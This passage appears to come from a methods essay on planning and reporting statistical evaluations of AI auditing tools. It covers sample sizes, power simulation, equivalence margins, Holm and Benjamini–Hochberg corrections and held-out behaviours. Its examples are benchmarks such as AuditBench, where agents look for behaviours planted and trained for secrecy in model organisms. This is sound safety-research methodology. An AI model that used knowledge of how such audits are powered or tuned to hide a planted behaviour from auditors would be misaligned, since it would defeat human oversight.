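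The exact value of m isn't critical. If a behaviour costs as much as 50 runs, halving or doubling the best m raises the standard error by only about 6 per cent. At that price, the layout with 10 behaviours costs as much as 1,500 runs, and the one with 100 costs as much as 6,000. The price of the 10-behaviour layout would also cover 20 behaviours with 12 runs each, which would lower the standard error from 6.7 to 5.5 points.

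*Position* (2025), a paper on what evaluations measure, recommends testing at least three rewordings of each question, so that researchers can estimate how much the wording matters, and putting any remaining effort into more questions. For an auditor, one run per condition is enough to calculate the standard error of the average uplift, because the variation in uplift between behaviours already includes the noise from single runs. Researchers need several runs per condition to estimate how much of that variation is noise.

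Judges also use part of the budget. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1.90 on each CHIVE investigation, including $0.75 for five judge readings. They think one reading would probably have been enough, which would have saved about $0.60 per investigation and let them run nearly half again as many for the same money. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, scored the same replies twice and found that the judge contributed only 2 to 16 per cent of the noise. Adding questions would therefore have improved precision far more than using a more consistent judge. Neither argument accounts for mistakes that a judge makes every time.

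The supply of test cases can also run out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions made up about 80 per cent of the variance on the MMLU knowledge test. Its plan was therefore to add questions first, then vary the prompts once all 200 available questions had been used. An auditor with no more behaviours to test would similarly learn more from new training methods or reworded instructions than from further identical runs.

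Researchers must also decide whether to train each behaviour in several ways. Suppose the training method adds further variation in uplift, with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 14 behaviours trained in four ways and 16 runs per model, as in AuditBench, the standard error is 6.2 points. With 56 different behaviours, each trained in one of the four ways, it is 4.1 points. But AuditBench's layout is better for comparing training methods, because every method is used on the same behaviours.

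### Finding the power by simulation

The formulas assume that the differences between behaviours are roughly normal. In practice, many behaviours may show no uplift because the agent always finds them or never does, while a few show a large one. A simulation can include this:

1. For each behaviour, draw a success rate without the tool and one with it. Beta(0.35, 0.65) and Beta(0.45, 0.55) distributions give averages of 35 and 45 per cent and a correlation of 0.5 between runs on the same behaviour. Draw the two rates together so that behaviours that are easy without the tool also tend to be easy with it, and adjust the strength of this link until the uplifts vary by τ.
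2. Simulate m runs at each rate and count the successes.
3. Analyse the results exactly as planned for the real experiment, for example with a t-test on the k differences.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.
5. Set both averages to 35 per cent and repeat. About 5 per cent of the results should be significant. If there are many more, the planned test is unsuitable.

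With 2,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80 per cent has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. Simulation also works when the number of clusters can't change. *Empirical Power and Sample Size Calculations for Cluster-Randomized and Cluster-Randomized Crossover Studies* used 500 simulated datasets per setting to plan a medical trial with only eight employer health plans, varying the number of patients in each.

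The main weakness is the assumed τ. An estimate of τ from 14 behaviours has a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.6 times the estimate, and the number of behaviours needed grows with τ². Researchers could re-estimate τ partway through, but *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that nobody knows when such interim estimates of clustering become stable, so planning with a high value is safer.

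Ignoring clustering when planning an evaluation can waste many runs. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) used a pilot to calculate that it needed 55 pairs of results per model, assuming the pairs were independent. The experiment ran each of 36 tasks 13 times, giving 468 pairs. The design effect was as high as 12.4, and in that case the 468 pairs carried about as much information as 38 independent ones, hardly more than the number of tasks. The paper acknowledges that the number of tasks was not based on a calculation.

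The paper also says that an observed effect of 27.6 points can be neither shown nor ruled out, because it is below the detectable minimum of 34.9. That comparison is too strict, because an observed effect needs to be only about 70 per cent of the detectable minimum (1.96/2.8) to be significant. The minimum is the size at which a true effect would be significant in 80 per cent of tests. After the experiment, researchers should look at the confidence interval instead.

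### How to argue that a tool doesn't help

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that a tool is useless. With 10 behaviours and 50 runs each, an estimated uplift of zero would have a 90% interval reaching 12 points, so the tool could still have the ten-point uplift the researchers were looking for.

To argue for "no useful uplift", researchers choose an equivalence margin, the smallest uplift that would matter, before they see the results. They then check whether the upper end of the 90% interval is below the margin. They use a 90% interval because, if the true uplift equalled the margin, the upper end would fall below the margin only 5% of the time. To show that the tool makes no important difference in either direction, they also check that the lower end is above minus the margin.

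If the true uplift is zero, the number of behaviours needed for an 80 per cent chance of success is:

k = (1.645 + 0.84)² (τ² + s²/m)/margin²

With five runs per behaviour, a margin of ten points requires about 56 behaviours and a margin of five points requires about 220. Choosing a wider margin after seeing the interval would make almost any null result look conclusive.

Kaplan reports the smallest margin each result would support, so readers can apply their own. The paper also gives ±5 points as a reference, but discloses that this wasn't fixed before the measurements. One result would have met that five-point margin, but only in the setting tested. After fine-tuning on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, a model that reasons before answering gave well-aligned answers only 1.2 points less often than a version trained on correct advice (95% interval from 3.2 points less to 1.4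 more). With its reasoning switched off, the same model gave well-aligned answers 30 points less often.

Karvonen and colleagues found no uplift on CHIVE. Their intervals for the change in AUROC all include zero, but the upper ends matter more because they show how large the uplift could plausibly be. The best of 13 combinations of tool and settings improved AUROC by only 0.004, and picking the best of 13 tends to exaggerate the improvement, so the estimates support the finding. If the researchers had fixed a margin in advance, such as 0.03, they could have tested directly whether any uplift was smaller than that.

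### One comparison out of 672

AuditBench compared 12 tools with the default agent on 56 models, which allows 672 comparisons. In one of them, on the model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent with SAEs succeeded in 8 of 16 runs and the default agent in 1 of 16 (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.015). If no tool made any difference, up to 10 of the 672 comparisons would be expected to give a p-value that low.

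Sheshadri and colleagues used this case only to illustrate how a tool can guide an agent, and said other tools also worked on this model. The p-value is not evidence about SAEs in general.

Holm's correction limits the chance of any false positive across all comparisons to 5 per cent. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 0.05/M, where M is the number of comparisons. They compare the next with 0.05/(M − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

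The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05i/M, finds the last one that is small enough, and accepts it and all smaller ones. For five tools, the two methods give:

| p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant? | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Significant? |
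|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.010 | Yes | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.021 | 0.017 | No | 0.03 | Yes |
| 0.045 | 0.025 | No | 0.04 | No |
| 0.300 | 0.050 | No | 0.05 | No |

Holm is better for deciding which tools to recommend, and Benjamini–Hochberg for choosing which to test further, since a false lead then wastes only another experiment. Holm's guarantee holds however the results are related, while Benjamini–Hochberg's requires some conditions on how they are related. This matters because tools often share a baseline, so one unlucky set of baseline runs makes every tool look better.

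With 672 comparisons, Holm's first threshold is about 0.00007. The SAE result's p-value is far above that. On the same model, activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 runs (p ≈ 0.000007) and scaffolded text completion in 15 of 16 (p ≈ 0.0000009), so both would pass.

The correction must cover every comparison the researchers made, including those they leave out of the paper. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, runs all the pairwise comparisons and corrects for the full set. Because of the correction, researchers need about 75 per cent more behaviours to test 12 tools with Holm's first threshold than to test one. If they name a single main comparison in advance, it needs no correction.

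### Keeping tuning and test cases apart

Correcting p-values doesn't correct the winning tool's measured uplift. Suppose 12 tools are all useless and their errors are independent. The best of them will show an average uplift of about 11 points with 10 behaviours and 50 runs per behaviour, or about 5 points with 100 behaviours and 5 runs per behaviour. A shared baseline makes the errors more alike and reduces these figures somewhat.

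Testing the winner on new behaviours removes this inflation. Kaplan did something similar after a pilot on seven aspects of a model's behaviour, keeping the two that had shifted most and writing new questions for both. On one of them, the shift shrank from about 18 points to 12. The pilot's interval ran from 7 to 30, so chance alone could explain the drop, but selection would also produce one.

Researchers should also reserve whole behaviours for the final test. The 12 AuditBench models on which Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools cover six behaviours. Of the other 44 models, 12 cover the same six behaviours with different training for secrecy, so the 44 aren't a clean test set. Excluding all six behaviours leaves 8 behaviours and 32 models. With τ at 20 points, this raises the standard error of an uplift from 5.6 to 7.4 points.

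The leakage is probably small, because the researchers tuned the tools on whether their outputs contained evidence of the behaviour, not on whether the agent succeeded. Most of the settings they describe tuning belong to tools that read or change activations. Those tools still did worse than the scaffolded ones, so an advantage from tuning can't explain their place in the ranking.

Preregistering the plan, as Kane and colleagues did for their choice of model organisms, lets readers check that researchers didn't choose the comparison or the test cases after seeing the results. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) fixed its questions, main comparison and token budget in advance, and counted every failed run as a zero. For a tool test, the plan should also include a rule for when to stop. If researchers check for significance at five equally spaced points and stop as soon as they find it, a useless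 tool will pass about 14 per cent of the time instead of 5. Researchers can still run unplanned analyses if they label them as exploratory.

### When a small test is the right choice

If each behaviour takes as many resources as 50 runs, a full answer to the planning problem requires 49 behaviours and 1,176 runs, which together take the resources of about 3,600 runs. AuditBench's 11,648 runs allowed the agent to generate about 290 million tokens, in addition to the resources needed to build 56 organisms.

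A small test makes more sense while a tool is still changing. Ten runs would almost certainly have been enough to show that AuditBench's agents often ignored plain text completion. Sheshadri and colleagues used tests that required fewer resources and no agent to choose between versions of a tool. Because of the tool-to-agent gap, a few agent runs are still worth doing before a large experiment.

A small test is also enough to refute a bold claim or detect a very large effect. If researchers can build only one organism, they should limit their claims to that organism.

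Using behaviours that arise naturally can make a large test affordable. The CHIVE evaluation run cost about $3,300 for 1,736 investigations, not counting the target model's computing costs. Such behaviours suit tests of whether an agent can explain a known behaviour, but they can't replace planted behaviours in tests of whether it can find something it hasn't been told about.

### What a report should state

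- The claim, the unit it generalises over, and the smallest difference that matters.
- The number of behaviours, target models per behaviour, runs per model and judge readings per run.
- How the researchers chose and trained the behaviours, and how often each organism shows its behaviour.
- The agent, the baseline, and the token limit and number of guesses for each.
- The marking rule, the judge's error rates and the number of false findings.
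- The paired uplift with a 95% interval clustered by behaviour, and the results for each behaviour.
- For a claim of no uplift, the equivalence margin and when the researchers chose it.
- Every tool, setting and comparison tried, and any correction for their number.
- Which behaviours the researchers used for tuning and which they kept for the test.
- What they fixed in advance, when they stopped, and how they treated failed or excluded runs.
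- Where readers can get the result of every run.
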